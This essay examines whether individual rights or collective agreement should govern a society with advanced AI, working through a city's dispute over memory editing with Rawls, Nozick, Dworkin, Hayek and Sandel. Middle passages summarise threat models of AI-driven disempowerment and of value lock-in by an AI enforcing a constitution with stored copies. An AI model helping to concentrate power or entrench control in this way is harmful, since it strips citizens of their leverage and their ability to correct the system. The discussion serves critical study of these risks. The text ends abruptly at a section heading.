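# Individual rights or collective consensus as the governing principle for a society transformed by advanced AI

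## What does it mean to put individual rights or collective agreement first?

Every society makes decisions that bind people who dislike them, and political philosophers have long argued over what gives it the authority to do so. On the rights-first view, individuals' rights and preferences are more basic than anything a group agrees on, and they limit what the group may decide. On the consensus-first view, rights must get their content or authority from collective agreement because people disagree about what rights anyone has.

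The argument long predates AI, but past governments could carry out only part of what they decided. Advanced AI, here meaning AI that can do most human work, including research and administration, at or above human level, would loosen that limit. A society with such systems could carry out almost any decision, but it would still have to settle which decisions it is entitled to make.

### A city of 1,000 people

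Suppose a city has 1,000 residents and an AI that can enforce any rule. A safe procedure lets people edit their own memories, for example to dull or remove the memory of an accident. 100 residents want to use it, and the other 900 want the city to forbid it. Assume for now that an edit affects only the person who has it, so nobody erases the memory of a crime they witnessed or a debt they owe.

Everyone in the city has preferences, which are what they would choose between given options. An individual right is a person's claim that others, including majorities, have a duty to respect, whereas a preference need not place a duty on anyone. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld broke familiar rights down into four components, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* sets out and which fit the city well. A resident has a privilege to edit her memories if she has no duty not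 to. She has a claim if other people have a duty to her not to interfere. She has a power if she can change these duties herself, for instance by waiving her claim so that a doctor may operate. She has an immunity if other people cannot change her rights or duties for her.

The immunity matters most for this debate. In the encyclopedia's example, the US Congress has no power under the Constitution to impose on citizens a duty to kneel daily before a cross. A resident with only a privilege and a claim may edit her memories, but 900 votes can later impose a duty on her not to. The 100 need an immunity so that a vote cannot impose that duty.

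Philosophers also disagree about what rights are for. Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over other people's duties, which makes her, in H. L. A. Hart's phrase, "a small scale sovereign". Interest theorists hold that a right serves its holder's interests. A will theorist can defend the 100 without asking whether memory editing is good for them, while an interest theorist has to address that question and may have to argue that their interest in deciding for themselves outweighs the regret some of them will feel.

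In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) ask why someone with rights over her life, liberty and property is subject to the coercive authority of a powerful state at all. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats legitimacy as a virtue of institutions and of the decisions made within them, and the term can be used descriptively (do people accept this authority?) or normatively (should they?). Only the normative sense matters here, in which legitimacy is the moral standing of an institution to make and enforce decisions that bind people who disagree. A decision can be legitimate without being right, so a resident may think the ban foolish and still think the city was entitled to pass it.

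If the city puts rights first, and if a person's own memory belongs to the private domain (the choices, such as those over one's body and mind, that belong to one person alone), the 100 may go ahead. Under majority rule, the ban passes by 900 to 100, and it would also pass if the city required a majority of two thirds or three quarters.

Under a unanimity rule, the outcome depends on whether the city already has a ban. Introducing a ban takes 1,000 votes, and only 900 people support it. Lifting an existing ban also takes 1,000 votes, and only 100 people support that. Everybody's veto therefore protects the 100 only if the city happened to start without a ban, even though unanimity seems to be the form of collective agreement that best protects individuals.

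The initial headcount doesn't determine the result of deliberated agreement, because residents exchange reasons before they decide. The 900 may shrink to 400, or the 100 may come to accept a waiting period and a second opinion. Theorists disagree about whether deliberation must end in agreement or only precede a vote. In everyday speech, "consensus" can mean any of these three forms, so it helps to specify which one is meant each time.

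The rights-first answer is not automatic either, because it depends on memory editing being a private matter, which the 900 may deny. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects that people will probably become able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. He imagines a zealot who makes his faith immune to evidence, and strong social pressure on everybody else to fix approved views in the same way. If memory editing went like that, it would change the electorate as well as the people who chose it. The simple version of the case stipulates that this doesn't happen, but in a real city somebody would have to decide whether it does.

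### Three meanings of "more basic"

Calling individual rights more basic than collective agreement can mean at least three things. It can mean that agreement matters because individuals have rights, such as the right to a say. It can mean that no agreement may decide certain things. Or it can mean that when an individual's choice conflicts with the collective's decision, the individual's choice stands. People easily move from one of these claims to another, which is a mistake.

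British reformers wanted a bill of rights that courts could enforce against Parliament, and they assumed that anyone who believed in rights would want one too. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron believed in rights but disagreed with the reformers in *A Right-Based Critique of Constitutional Rights* (1993). In a theory of politics, he explains, one judgment is more basic than another if it supports the other. A right against unreasonable searches of one's home rests on the importance of privacy, which may rest in turn on the importance of autonomy. But a basic judgment can support conclusions of a different kind. John Rawls's theory of justice plausibly rests on a right to equal concern and respect, yet one of the two principles he derives from it, the Difference Principle, judges inequalities by what they do for the worst off and is not about rights at all. Conversely, utilitarians start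 from total welfare but may end up recommending firm individual rights, because people who treat certain rules as absolute often do more good than people who calculate the effects of each act.

An individual right can have priority in explanation without limiting what the majority may decide. If we start only from the right of each of the city's 1,000 people to take part in governing it on equal terms, each person gets one vote. They disagree but need one rule, and their votes count equally, so the majority wins and the ban passes. That right explains why the result deserves respect, but it does not give the 100 the final say. This is close to Waldron's position. He thinks the right to democratic participation is deeply connected to the autonomy and responsibility that people prize in other liberties, and that it extends to questions of high principle, including which rights people have.

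Rights can limit collective agreement without giving the individual the final say. Suppose the city adopts a charter that bars the council from regulating the private domain. The 900 claim that memory is not wholly private and the 100 claim that it is, so a court, the council or the AI has to rule. If a resident loses that case, the charter still limits the majority, but she has no final say over her own memory. Waldron expects courts to become the main forum in which a society with a bill of rights revises those rights, giving a few judges an authority that neither the individual nor the majority has.

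He concludes that, in general, a theory of rights needs a separate theory of authority, meaning an account of how people should decide when they disagree about which decision is right. "Let the right decision be made" cannot be the rule, because people disagree about which decision that is.

Giving individuals the final say need not be based on rights. A utilitarian city might leave decisions about memory to each resident simply because each knows her own past best. Such a rule also limits the council, at least in effect, because any resident may disregard its bans on the matter.

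None of this refutes the rights-first view, because a further premise could fill the gap that Waldron identifies. One might argue that an equal vote is worth little to someone if the majority can make rules about their mind, or that some rights are side constraints, which nobody may violate even to prevent more violations of the same kind. The case for putting collective agreement first has a similar gap, because even if everyone should have a say in common decisions, it does not follow that every decision is a common one.

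### What advanced AI would change

People who bring advanced AI into this dispute usually assume one or more things about the future of power: that rulers will stop needing their citizens, that enforcement will become cheap and nearly complete, or that early choices will last. Some people doubt each of these assumptions.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens as well as they do largely because they depend on them to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes and fight. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, the paper connects public education and wider political rights to this need, since a state that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has reason to give people something in return. Even a dictator needs human beings to staff the security services. Citizens visibly steer a state through elections, but the paper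 suggests that the state's dependence on them matters more, and that people underrate it because nobody has seen a state without it.

Rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources, are the closest thing to a test. When a government does not tax its citizens, they take less part in politics, and rulers can use the income to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. An AI-run economy could spread that condition to many more countries. If AI systems do most of the work, taxes come from AI profits and the state loses a reason to invest in its people. If machines replace police and soldiers, nobody is left in the chain of command who might refuse an order. Elections may continue but have less and less effect on what the government does.

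If whoever controls the AI needs nothing from the city's 1,000 residents, neither the right of the 100 nor the vote of the 900 has any force behind it. This loss of leverage is a reason to think that both would need some new support, but it is not by itself an argument for putting rights over majorities.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the possibility that AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, unlikely but worth studying. He writes that AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented human freedom. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts the whole account of gradual decline. He objects that in this account every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that real societies interpret what is happening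 to them, mobilise and fight back, and he expects that conflict to redirect the path of AI or even reverse it.

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw the question of why people would not notice and resist. They answer that companies profiting from replacing workers can spend the profit on influencing law and opinion, so losses in one domain weaken resistance in the next. This seems only a partial answer, because companies have long been able to buy influence and people have sometimes beaten them anyway. Still, Jedlička's objection challenges the forecast more than the mechanism. He gives good reasons to expect a struggle before citizens lose their leverage, but no reason to think that a state that no longer needed them would treat them well. Strikes and tax revolts also work only while someone needs the labour and the taxes, so the outcome depends heavily on how early the struggle comes.

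Enforcement is incomplete today. Most people obey most laws voluntarily, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. Officials also apply rules with discretion, and security forces can refuse orders. If an ordinary city banned memory editing, a few doctors would probably offer it quietly and a few police officers would ignore it. The prediction about enforcement is that AI surveillance, autonomous units and systems that predict unrest could close these gaps. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI is already used in video surveillance and is being tested for accurate lie detection. Testing does not show that the technology works, and there is no evidence yet that enforcement can become nearly complete across a whole society. Jedlička lists counter-mobilisation and reactance (people's tendency to push back when someone restricts their freedom) among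 the forces that such forecasts leave out.

Losing a vote today rarely means losing everything, because the losers can evade, delay and plead with officials. If the prediction comes true, perfect enforcement will remove those options for everybody, and the 100 will lose completely. The same enforcement could protect them just as completely if it upheld their right instead.

The last prediction concerns lock-in, a state in which nobody can in practice change a society's values or institutions. MacAskill's essay for Forethought explains why the term is hard to define. Defining it as the impossibility of change leaves out rulers who could change course but never will. A definition based on some arrangement persisting would exclude a society that keeps changing along a path set by one early event. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that allows for degrees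 of lock-in: a feature of the future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before and far less afterwards.

He also describes how a dominant power could bring it about. It trains an advanced AI to understand a constitution and to aim to enforce it. It gives that AI authority over the police and the military, whose own machines must obey the constitution and watch for anyone who builds machines that do not. The dominant power stores copies of the AI in many places. Because systems that learn may drift, it occasionally reloads the original to check later versions against it, as if Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton to settle a constitutional dispute. Longer lives could add to the effect by letting the same people hold power indefinitely, as could the power to choose the next generation's values.

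Rapid technological progress would make the early choices worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could bring a century's technological progress in under ten years, while people would still deliberate at roughly the same pace as before. In their thought experiment, history runs ten times faster and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Deliberated agreement would suffer more from this than other forms of collective agreement, because it takes the longest.

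MacAskill is not confident that the events he describes will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, which is far short of complete lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. His review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, titled *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), points out that firms, cities and nations change their values even though they are roughly immortal, and that software rots even though it can be copied forever. Hanson argued that only a single power that both kept its values and took over the world could freeze them, and he doubts that one AI would pull so far ahead of the rest. Reloading the original is a fair reply to the point about rot, provided someone can build an AI that reliably has the constitution as its goal in the first place, but it does not address rivals outside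 the system.

Hanson also worries that a central authority strong enough to keep values open to change while everyone deliberates is strong enough to lock them in. MacAskill had conceded something similar in the book, in what he calls the lock-in paradox. To prevent a lock-in of values, people may have to lock in some institutions. Rights are institutions too, so if the city's AI makes the first rule permanent, a charter that forever bars votes on memory editing binds residents born a century later, just as a ban passed by 900 to 100 does.

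## Why might individual rights come before collective agreement?

A charter that permanently barred votes on memory editing would bind people who never agreed to it, so it would need a better justification than 100 residents having once wanted to edit their memories. Some rights theorists start from the fact that people lead separate lives, others from what individuals know about themselves or from what makes consent valid. Still others argue that it is unfair to count preferences about how other people live. These arguments support different conclusions, and some protect the 100 residents much better than others.

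### One person's loss and another person's gain

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised in 1999), John Rawls objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". One person may accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later. Classical utilitarianism, which holds that the best institutions produce the greatest total satisfaction, applies this reasoning to whole societies, so a loss to some people is worth imposing if others gain more. Rawls explains that utilitarians get from one person to a society by imagining an impartial spectator with perfect sympathy, who experiences everybody's desires as if they were his own, weighs them by intensity and adjusts the rules of society to satisfy as much of the whole as he can. But no such spectator exists, and the desires he combines belong to different people.

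Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, pressed the same point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The argument they share runs roughly as follows:

1. A person may accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain because the gain is hers too.
2. When one person loses and a different person gains, neither of them has both the loss and the gain.
3. Society is not a further person who has both.
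4. So a larger gain to others does not make good one person's loss, and does not by itself justify forcing the loss on her.

Suppose living among people with edited memories would cause each of the city's 900 one unit of distress, a slight unease, while editing would spare each of the 100 five units. A ban would then prevent 900 units of distress and leave 500 in place, so the impartial spectator would ban editing. But no single person suffers 900 units. If we consider people separately, each supporter of the ban has one unit at stake, and each of the 100 has five.

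Thomas Nagel objected to Nozick's version in *Libertarianism Without Foundations*, reprinted in 1981. He replied that people can weigh one person's loss against another's gain without imagining a social entity that has both. They need only believe, as most people do, that it is better for each of ten people to receive a benefit than for one person to receive it. A doctor who can cure either ten patients or one of the same illness will probably cure the ten, without thinking of them as a single person. Nagel seems right. The premises show that the loser gets no compensation, but the argument needs another premise to show that only compensation could justify her loss.

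Rawls claimed less for the argument from the separateness of persons than Nozick did. He thought it showed that nobody can reach a principle for society *merely* by extending the principle that suits one person, but he conceded that people choosing principles together might still choose some form of utilitarianism. To rule that out he needed the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own particular aims. The separateness of persons also does not settle which rights people have, and the two philosophers reached very different conclusions. Rawls permits economic inequalities only if they are in everyone's interest, while Nozick concludes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, that the only legitimate state is a minimal one that protects life, liberty, property and contract.

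Utilitarians can still recommend firm rights, as rules that do more good when people follow them without calculating the consequences. Rawls says this makes the priority of justice "a socially useful illusion". On this view, even excessive zeal for the rules is useful, because it offsets a natural temptation to break them. The weakness of this defence for the 100 is that it depends on facts that could change. If people should keep the rules mainly because they are bad at spotting exceptions, an AI that spotted them reliably would remove much of the reason for keeping the rules.

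The argument from separateness counts against a ban only if the council defends the ban by adding up welfare. The council could instead argue, as Waldron would, that the vote was fair, without claiming that 900 small worries outweigh 100 large ones.

### One violation to prevent five

A society could give rights great weight and still permit terrible things to be done to individuals. Suppose a gang is about to erase the memories of five residents by force. The gang needs an access code that a sixth resident remembers, and the police can stop it only by erasing her memory of the code. She has done nothing wrong and refuses to have the memory erased.

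If the aim is to minimize rights violations, the police should go ahead. Let *V(a)* be the total number of violations, weighted by seriousness, that anyone commits if the police take action *a*. Here *V*(erase) = 1 and *V*(refrain) = 5, so the police choose to erase. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but replaces happiness with the non-violation of rights. His example is an official who punishes an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise burn part of a town and kill people there.

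Under a side constraint, the police instead begin by ruling out every action in which they would themselves violate someone's rights, and then choose among the remaining actions according to their goals. They rule out erasing the code without comparing it with the five. Giving the police the goal of minimizing their *own* violations would not have the same effect. They would still violate one person's right today to avoid violating five people's rights tomorrow, which a side constraint also forbids.

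This looks irrational, and Nozick raises the objection himself by asking why, if non-violation is so important, it isn't the goal. He answers with Kant's principle that individuals are ends and not merely means. He gives the example of a tool lent on the condition that nobody uses it in a certain way unless the gain is above some amount. Even with that condition, it is still a tool. Likewise, a person whose rights give way whenever enough other people would benefit is, on this view, still a resource for them. The five victims are inviolable too, and the gang wrongs each of them, but that doesn't make the sixth resident a means of rescuing them.

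Nozick builds on this to argue for a ban on aggression against another person. He holds that morality contains side constraints, and that the best explanation for them is that individuals are distinct and none is a resource for others. He then derives the ban from that explanation. He admits that this is only a "promising sketch" and that an opponent could reject side constraints altogether, explain them in some other way, or accept that persons are distinct but deny that this rules out aggression.

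The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks the reasoning goes wrong earlier. In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), he argues that Nozick's chapter moves without justification from "to some extent" to "entirely". Granting that people are to some extent not resources for one another gives us rights that weigh a great deal, but not rights that outweigh everything. If the gang had 5,000 victims instead of five, many people who would have protected the sixth resident would change their minds. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or may give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Allowing such an exception is hard to reconcile with his example of the tool, which remained a tool because a large enough gain could override the condition on its use.

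If constraints do give way at some threshold, someone has to decide where it lies, and the residents will disagree. The same is true of borderline cases. If the gang had implanted in the sixth resident a device that was about to broadcast the code, she would be what Nozick calls an innocent threat, someone who is a cause of the danger without having chosen to be. He thinks different principles apply to innocent threats and allows defensive force against them, but says he will "tiptoe around" the details. So even a city that accepted side constraints would have much left to decide, and the constraints do not specify who should decide it.

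The 900 may also say that they want the ban for the sake of the 100. Nozick saw that his argument does not answer this, because a rule against sacrificing one person for another does not apply when the person who bears the burden is also the one who benefits. He says that ruling out paternalism (using force on people for their own good) requires recognizing that each individual has "his own life to lead".

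Nozick asks what it is about a person that gives this fact its importance. He considers rationality, free will and moral agency, finds none of them sufficient alone, and adds the ability to guide one's life by an overall conception of it. If people forgot each day's events every evening, he argues, they could not lead integrated lives, and it might be legitimate to treat them quite differently. A resident who dulls the memory of one accident so that she can drive again seems to be using the ability Nozick wants to protect. If she arranged to forget every day, she would be giving up that ability, and on his account her claim to be left alone would become less clear.

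He conjectures that the ability matters because a person gives their life meaning by shaping it. He then asks why we shouldn't maximise the total meaningfulness in the world, but postpones the answer. This leaves a large gap, because the question he postpones is the original one about constraints and goals.

### Preferences about other people's lives

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin looked for a defence of rights that even people who want government to satisfy as many preferences as possible could accept. He described rights as trumps. In a card game, the lowest trump beats the highest card of another suit, and a right similarly defeats an appeal to the general good that would otherwise succeed.

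Dworkin's argument rests on a distinction from *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. *Preference*, BLTC Research's short introduction to preference utilitarianism, sets out this distinction. Dworkin held that people's right to equal consideration requires the government to respect their personal preferences but ignore their external ones, since otherwise it counts some people double. If a resident wants to edit her memory and three friends want her to be able to, her wish is effectively counted four times. If three neighbours disapprove, their disapproval outweighs her wish. Either way, what she gets depends on how many people like her or approve of how she lives.

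However, a vote for the ban does not show whether the voter is worried about her own life or objects to how someone else lives. Dworkin argued that government must treat people as equals, and that it fails to do so when it counts external preferences. Because ordinary politics cannot filter these preferences out, he treated rights as a practical device to prevent the majority from deciding questions where external preferences would probably prevail.

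In the city example, whether the filter protects the 100 depends on an estimate of why the other 900 object. Each of the 900 had one unit of unease. If all of it is external, the total against editing falls from 900 to nothing, and the 100 win with their 500. But somebody might be uneasy because she expects her own colleagues to become unreliable witnesses to their shared past, and that is at least partly a preference about her own life. If a third of the unease is personal, 300 units remain and the 100 still win, but if two thirds is personal, 600 remain and the ban passes.

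"Double counting" is also probably the wrong name for the problem, since the friend's preference belongs to the friend and the government counts it once. Dworkin has to assume that letting people's fortunes depend on others' opinions of them is unequal treatment. But a free citizen's wish that nobody be a slave is also an external preference, as is a healthy person's wish that the sick get treatment, and it would be strange for a government to ignore these. A defender of Dworkin can reply that such people are stating a belief about justice, not a preference. But the 900 can say the same about themselves, and then someone has to judge whether their belief is correct.

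Rawls excludes fewer preferences than Dworkin does. He says that someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to this enjoyment, because it requires violating a principle he would have accepted in the original position. This rules out malicious preferences but still counts a wish for other people's health. However, Rawls has to know what justice requires before he can tell which satisfactions count, whereas Dworkin hoped to derive rights solely from counting people equally.

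If Dworkin is right about why we need rights, they are less basic than they seem. If an AI could reliably separate the personal part of each preference from the external part, the city could count only the personal parts and would no longer need the right. The city would still have to treat people as equals, but the 100 would lose whenever enough of their neighbours had enough of a personal stake.

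Rights and preferences therefore need separate defences. Putting individuals' preferences first cannot settle the dispute over memory editing, since the 900 who prefer the ban are individuals too. Defending a preference requires explaining why it matters that people get what they want and which wants count, and it is not obvious that a wish to control someone else's mind should count. To defend a right, one has to explain why other people have a duty. A resident with no interest in editing her memory has the same right to do it as the keenest of the 100. A resident who would prefer the clinic to open in the evenings has no right to that, though the clinic should perhaps take her preference into account.

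### Knowing one's own circumstances

The most familiar reason for letting people get what they want is that they know best what they want. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Hayek (1945) argued similarly in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a planner could calculate the best use of an economy's resources if he had all the relevant information, but no one ever does, because it is scattered among many people in pieces that often contradict each other. A shipper makes a living from knowing which tramp steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent from knowing about opportunities that last a few days. Turning such knowledge into statistics lumps together things whose differences matter for the planner's decision.

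Hayek concluded that the decisions should go to the "man on the spot", and he thought that prices supply the information this person also needs from elsewhere. If tin becomes scarcer, its users need to know only that it costs more. They economise without learning whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Applied to the city, the argument is that a good decision about a memory requires knowing what the memory does to a person and how much the alternatives matter to her. She knows this but can't convey all of it to a council or to 900 voters, so the decision will usually go better if she makes it. Applying Hayek's conclusions about tin to memories requires some care, and Mill is more relevant to memory editing. According to *Nozick on Rights*, a set of Pomona College course notes, Mill thought there was a utilitarian case for economic liberty but considered it separate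 from his case in *On Liberty* for freedom of thought, expression, association and deciding how to live.

Suppose the city's AI has followed each resident for years, with their permission, and predicts how they will feel about a decision a year later more accurately than they do. This seriously weakens the second premise. Hayek's planner failed because he had to work from aggregates, but an AI in constant contact with every resident could keep the details. Hayek granted that it is "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the market's solution, but he assumed that no such mind would exist.

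Suppose the AI forecasts that 30 of the 100 will regret the edit and 70 will be glad of it. If the only reason to let people choose is that they choose well, the city should stop the 30. This is a serious problem for anyone who bases the right on individuals' knowledge. But the forecast gives the 900 little support, because it is an equally good reason not to ban the edit for the other 70. Better prediction therefore shifts authority from the individual to the AI rather than to the majority.

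Parts of the argument survive. Hayek's man on the spot lacked outside information, and the obvious response to a resident about to make a mistake is to tell her the forecast. Most of the 30 may then change their minds, so the city has a reason to overrule only those who would ignore a good forecast. The AI also learns about people largely by watching them choose. If it chose for them, it would gradually lose the evidence that made it accurate, particularly about new options.

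Memory editing poses a further problem for forecasts because it can remove a person's capacity for regret. The AI may predict perfectly that the resident will be content afterward, but she still has to ask whether she wants to become that person. More data about her future feelings will not answer this, because the question is how much weight they should have in her decision now.

The argument that people know their own interests best justifies a presumption in favor of individual rights, but better prediction weakens that presumption. Mill also argued that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, even if someone else could design one that is better in itself. This is close to Nozick's idea that she has her own life to lead. Neither argument requires her to be a good judge of her interests, so better prediction doesn't undermine them. But defenders of either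 argument must still persuade people who see little value in a right to make mistakes.

### Consent and the power to refuse

Another argument starts from agreement itself and tries to show that it already presupposes rights:

1. An agreement binds only the people who consented to it.
2. A person has consented only if she could have refused.
3. Her refusal counts only if the matter was already hers to decide.
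4. So people must have rights before any agreement can bind them.

On this argument, the 900 may promise one another never to edit their memories, but the promise binds only them because the 100 did not make it.

Nozick cites John Locke for the view that nobody may be forced into civil society, and that those who refuse to join keep the liberty of the state of nature even if most people join. But he defines the state's fundamental coercive power as power that does not rest on the consent of the person it is applied to. He says any legitimacy this power has comes from the moral prohibitions it is permissible to enforce. On this view, the police may stop a murderer even if he never agreed to the law against murder.

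This is sensible, but it means the first premise is false as stated. Some rules bind people who never consented, and the question is which ones. Nozick answers that the limits on what people may do to one another also limit what they may do through a state. None of the 900 may forcibly prevent a neighbour from editing her memory, so they can't acquire the authority to do so by voting. This argument rests entirely on individual rights, and consent only explains how a person can give some of them up.

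Consent alone cannot explain why the 100 may refuse the ban, because a unanimity rule protects whatever arrangement the city already has. If the ban were already in place, the 900 could equally refuse to have it lifted. To say that the 100 may refuse and the 900 may not, we must already believe that a person's memory is hers. Defenders of the consensus-first view can reply that in ordinary life, rules about property and contract determine who may consent to what, and those rules come from legislatures and courts. But they still have to explain what made the first such rules binding. If the answer is a prior agreement, the same question arises about that agreement. If the answer is that the rules were good or fair, their authority did not come from agreement.

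As Rawls reports it, David Hume argued against Locke that basing obedience to government on a promise adds nothing, because people should keep promises and obey governments for the same reason, that society could not otherwise survive. Rawls replies that Hume missed the point of the contract. By utility Hume seems to mean everyone's long-term interest, and he never mentions gains to some that outweigh the disadvantages of others. Locke's equal rights rule out such trade-offs, because they permit only those departures from the state of nature that respect these rights and serve the common interest.

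Rawls's contract is hypothetical, based on what people *would* agree to in a fair situation. That may be an excellent way to find out what is fair, but no actual resident had a chance to say no, and the argument from consent was appealing because people could say no.

Even an actual chance to leave a society can be worth little if there is nowhere suitable to go. Nozick considers someone whose enemies buy all the land around him, so that he can't leave without trespassing. Buying a right of way in advance wouldn't help much, because it leaves open the question of "exit to where?" If every other city also bans memory editing, a resident doesn't agree to the ban by staying. Nozick's later proposal of many communities that people can join and leave depends on there being somewhere to go.

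### Persons and the communities that form them

All these arguments begin with individuals who already have aims, knowledge and claims. Communitarians object that people get these things from a community, so it makes no sense to put the individual first. In *Atomism* (first published in 1979), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor uses the title word loosely for seventeenth-century social contract theories and for later doctrines that inherited their view of society as in some sense made up of individuals.

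The crude version of this objection is easy to answer. If something depends on a community to exist, it doesn't follow that the community's decisions have priority over it in justification. A child owes her existence and her language to her parents, but this doesn't give them the right to make her decisions when she is 40. People also need farmers to survive, but that doesn't give farmers authority over everybody's rights.

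Taylor's argument is better than the crude version because it starts from the reasons people give for rights. Libertarians say that people have a right to choose because the capacity for autonomous choice is valuable. Taylor argues that if it is valuable, people ought to develop it in themselves and in others. Most people can develop it only in a society whose families and wider civilisation nourish it. So anyone who asserts the right must, to be consistent, also accept an obligation to belong to such a society and support its institutions.

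This seems a good argument against someone who claims rights but denies owing anything to the society that makes them usable. It also weakens Nozick's view that forcing one person to contribute to another's welfare violates her rights, though having an obligation doesn't by itself entitle others to enforce it. The argument gives much less support to the ban. Taylor says people are obliged to support a society because it sustains their capacity to choose, so a majority can hardly invoke that obligation to take away choices at will. The 900 would have to show that the edits damage the capacity itself, either in the person who has them or in the next generation. They might be able to show this for a procedure that made people incapable of changing their minds, but it would be much harder to show for one that dulled the memory of a car accident.

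Michael Sandel, an American political philosopher, argued that people's values, identity and sense of justice come from the communities and traditions they live in, whereas Rawls's theory needs a self that stands apart from all of them and chooses its ends. *Reassessing the Self* (2025) defends Rawls, arguing that Sandel confuses the original position, which is hypothetical, with Rawls's actual account of moral persons. People can imagine not knowing their religion in order to choose fair principles without claiming that they could live without one.

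The defence succeeds within its limits, and the separateness of persons requires even fewer assumptions than Rawls's critics suppose. A mother and her son may be so attached that neither could describe themselves without mentioning the other, but they are still two people. If the city takes the son's memory to benefit his mother, he is the one who loses it.

Dagger (1999), in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, warns that Sandel risks undermining the liberal principles he implicitly relies on, above all when he attacks the unencumbered self and appeals to the obligations of membership. A resident might, for example, belong to a religious community that forbids its members to dull their grief. She can't object to the prohibition as a member if her membership settles what she owes. But if she may question the prohibition or leave, she has a claim against her own community, as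 the rights-first view holds.

Sandel has another objection that these replies don't answer. In an essay based on a 1996 lecture, he connects Americans' growing sense of disempowerment with the idea that people are free when their will is independent of ties they haven't chosen, whether or not they govern themselves. A resident might have complete authority over her own memory but no influence on what her city teaches its children, whom it lets in or how it runs its AI. Nobody would have violated her private domain, but other people would decide most of what shaped her life.

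## What does advanced AI add to the case for individual rights?

If other people already decide most of what shapes a resident's life, whoever chooses the aims of a very powerful AI could decide almost all of it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed letting humanity as a whole choose those aims. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggested that the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, should do what humanity would want if people were in a better position to decide. He wanted a goal that programmers could give such a system without imposing their own morality on everyone else. Much of what AI adds to the case for individual rights comes from doubts about giving that much power to any single goal, even one drawn from everybody.

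### What humanity would want

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

The AI would extrapolate people's volitions from models of their minds, estimating what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's, and thinking faster gives people the better plan they would have found with another week to think. The wish to be a better person matters when someone's motives conflict. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, when in fact he hates Steve. If Fred believes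 that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan once the hatred faded, then killing Steve is not part of his volition. Growing up together is included because people change through living with others, which a model of someone thinking alone would miss.

These forecasts can go wrong, so Yudkowsky has the AI track three things. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how far those wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not she got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is today. She would readily accept a short-distance wish if someone explained it, but a long-distance one would make no sense to her.

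The AI then looks for coherence, which is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes. Clear and strongly held wishes count for more, so a slight, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted blocking an action to be easier than starting one. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

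In the city, the 100 residents strongly want to edit their memories, and many of the 900 might lose their unease if they knew more about the procedure. The 100 could therefore win despite being outnumbered nine to one. But it is unclear which side benefits from the rule that blocking is easier, because the 900 can say they only want the AI to prevent the edits, while the 100 can say they only want it to prevent enforcement of the ban. A unanimity rule has a similar problem.

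Yudkowsky changed his mind about these weighting rules while writing the paper. If changing the procedure requires a compromise, people may never be able to remove that requirement. The starting procedure has to be able to rewrite or replace itself, so he reclassified the rules as arrangements that humanity might choose later. He would include them at the start only if they did not obstruct a move to something better.

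Where people's wishes do not converge, the AI leaves the options open and waits for people to decide. If the forecast is too chaotic, it calls a programmer, suspends its work or shuts down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense, and he thinks it would be a mistake to force an answer by asking the AI a different question. The programmers could try a few plausible definitions of "want", but should not search through many until they liked the result. He also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or refuse it.

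He expected more convergence than today's disagreements suggest. Some disagreements rest on factual mistakes. Two groups that hate each other also want opposing things, while people who wish everyone well want the same thing. These points give some reason for hope but little evidence of convergence, since nobody has extrapolated even one person's volition in the way the proposal requires.

### Why Yudkowsky left out a bill of rights

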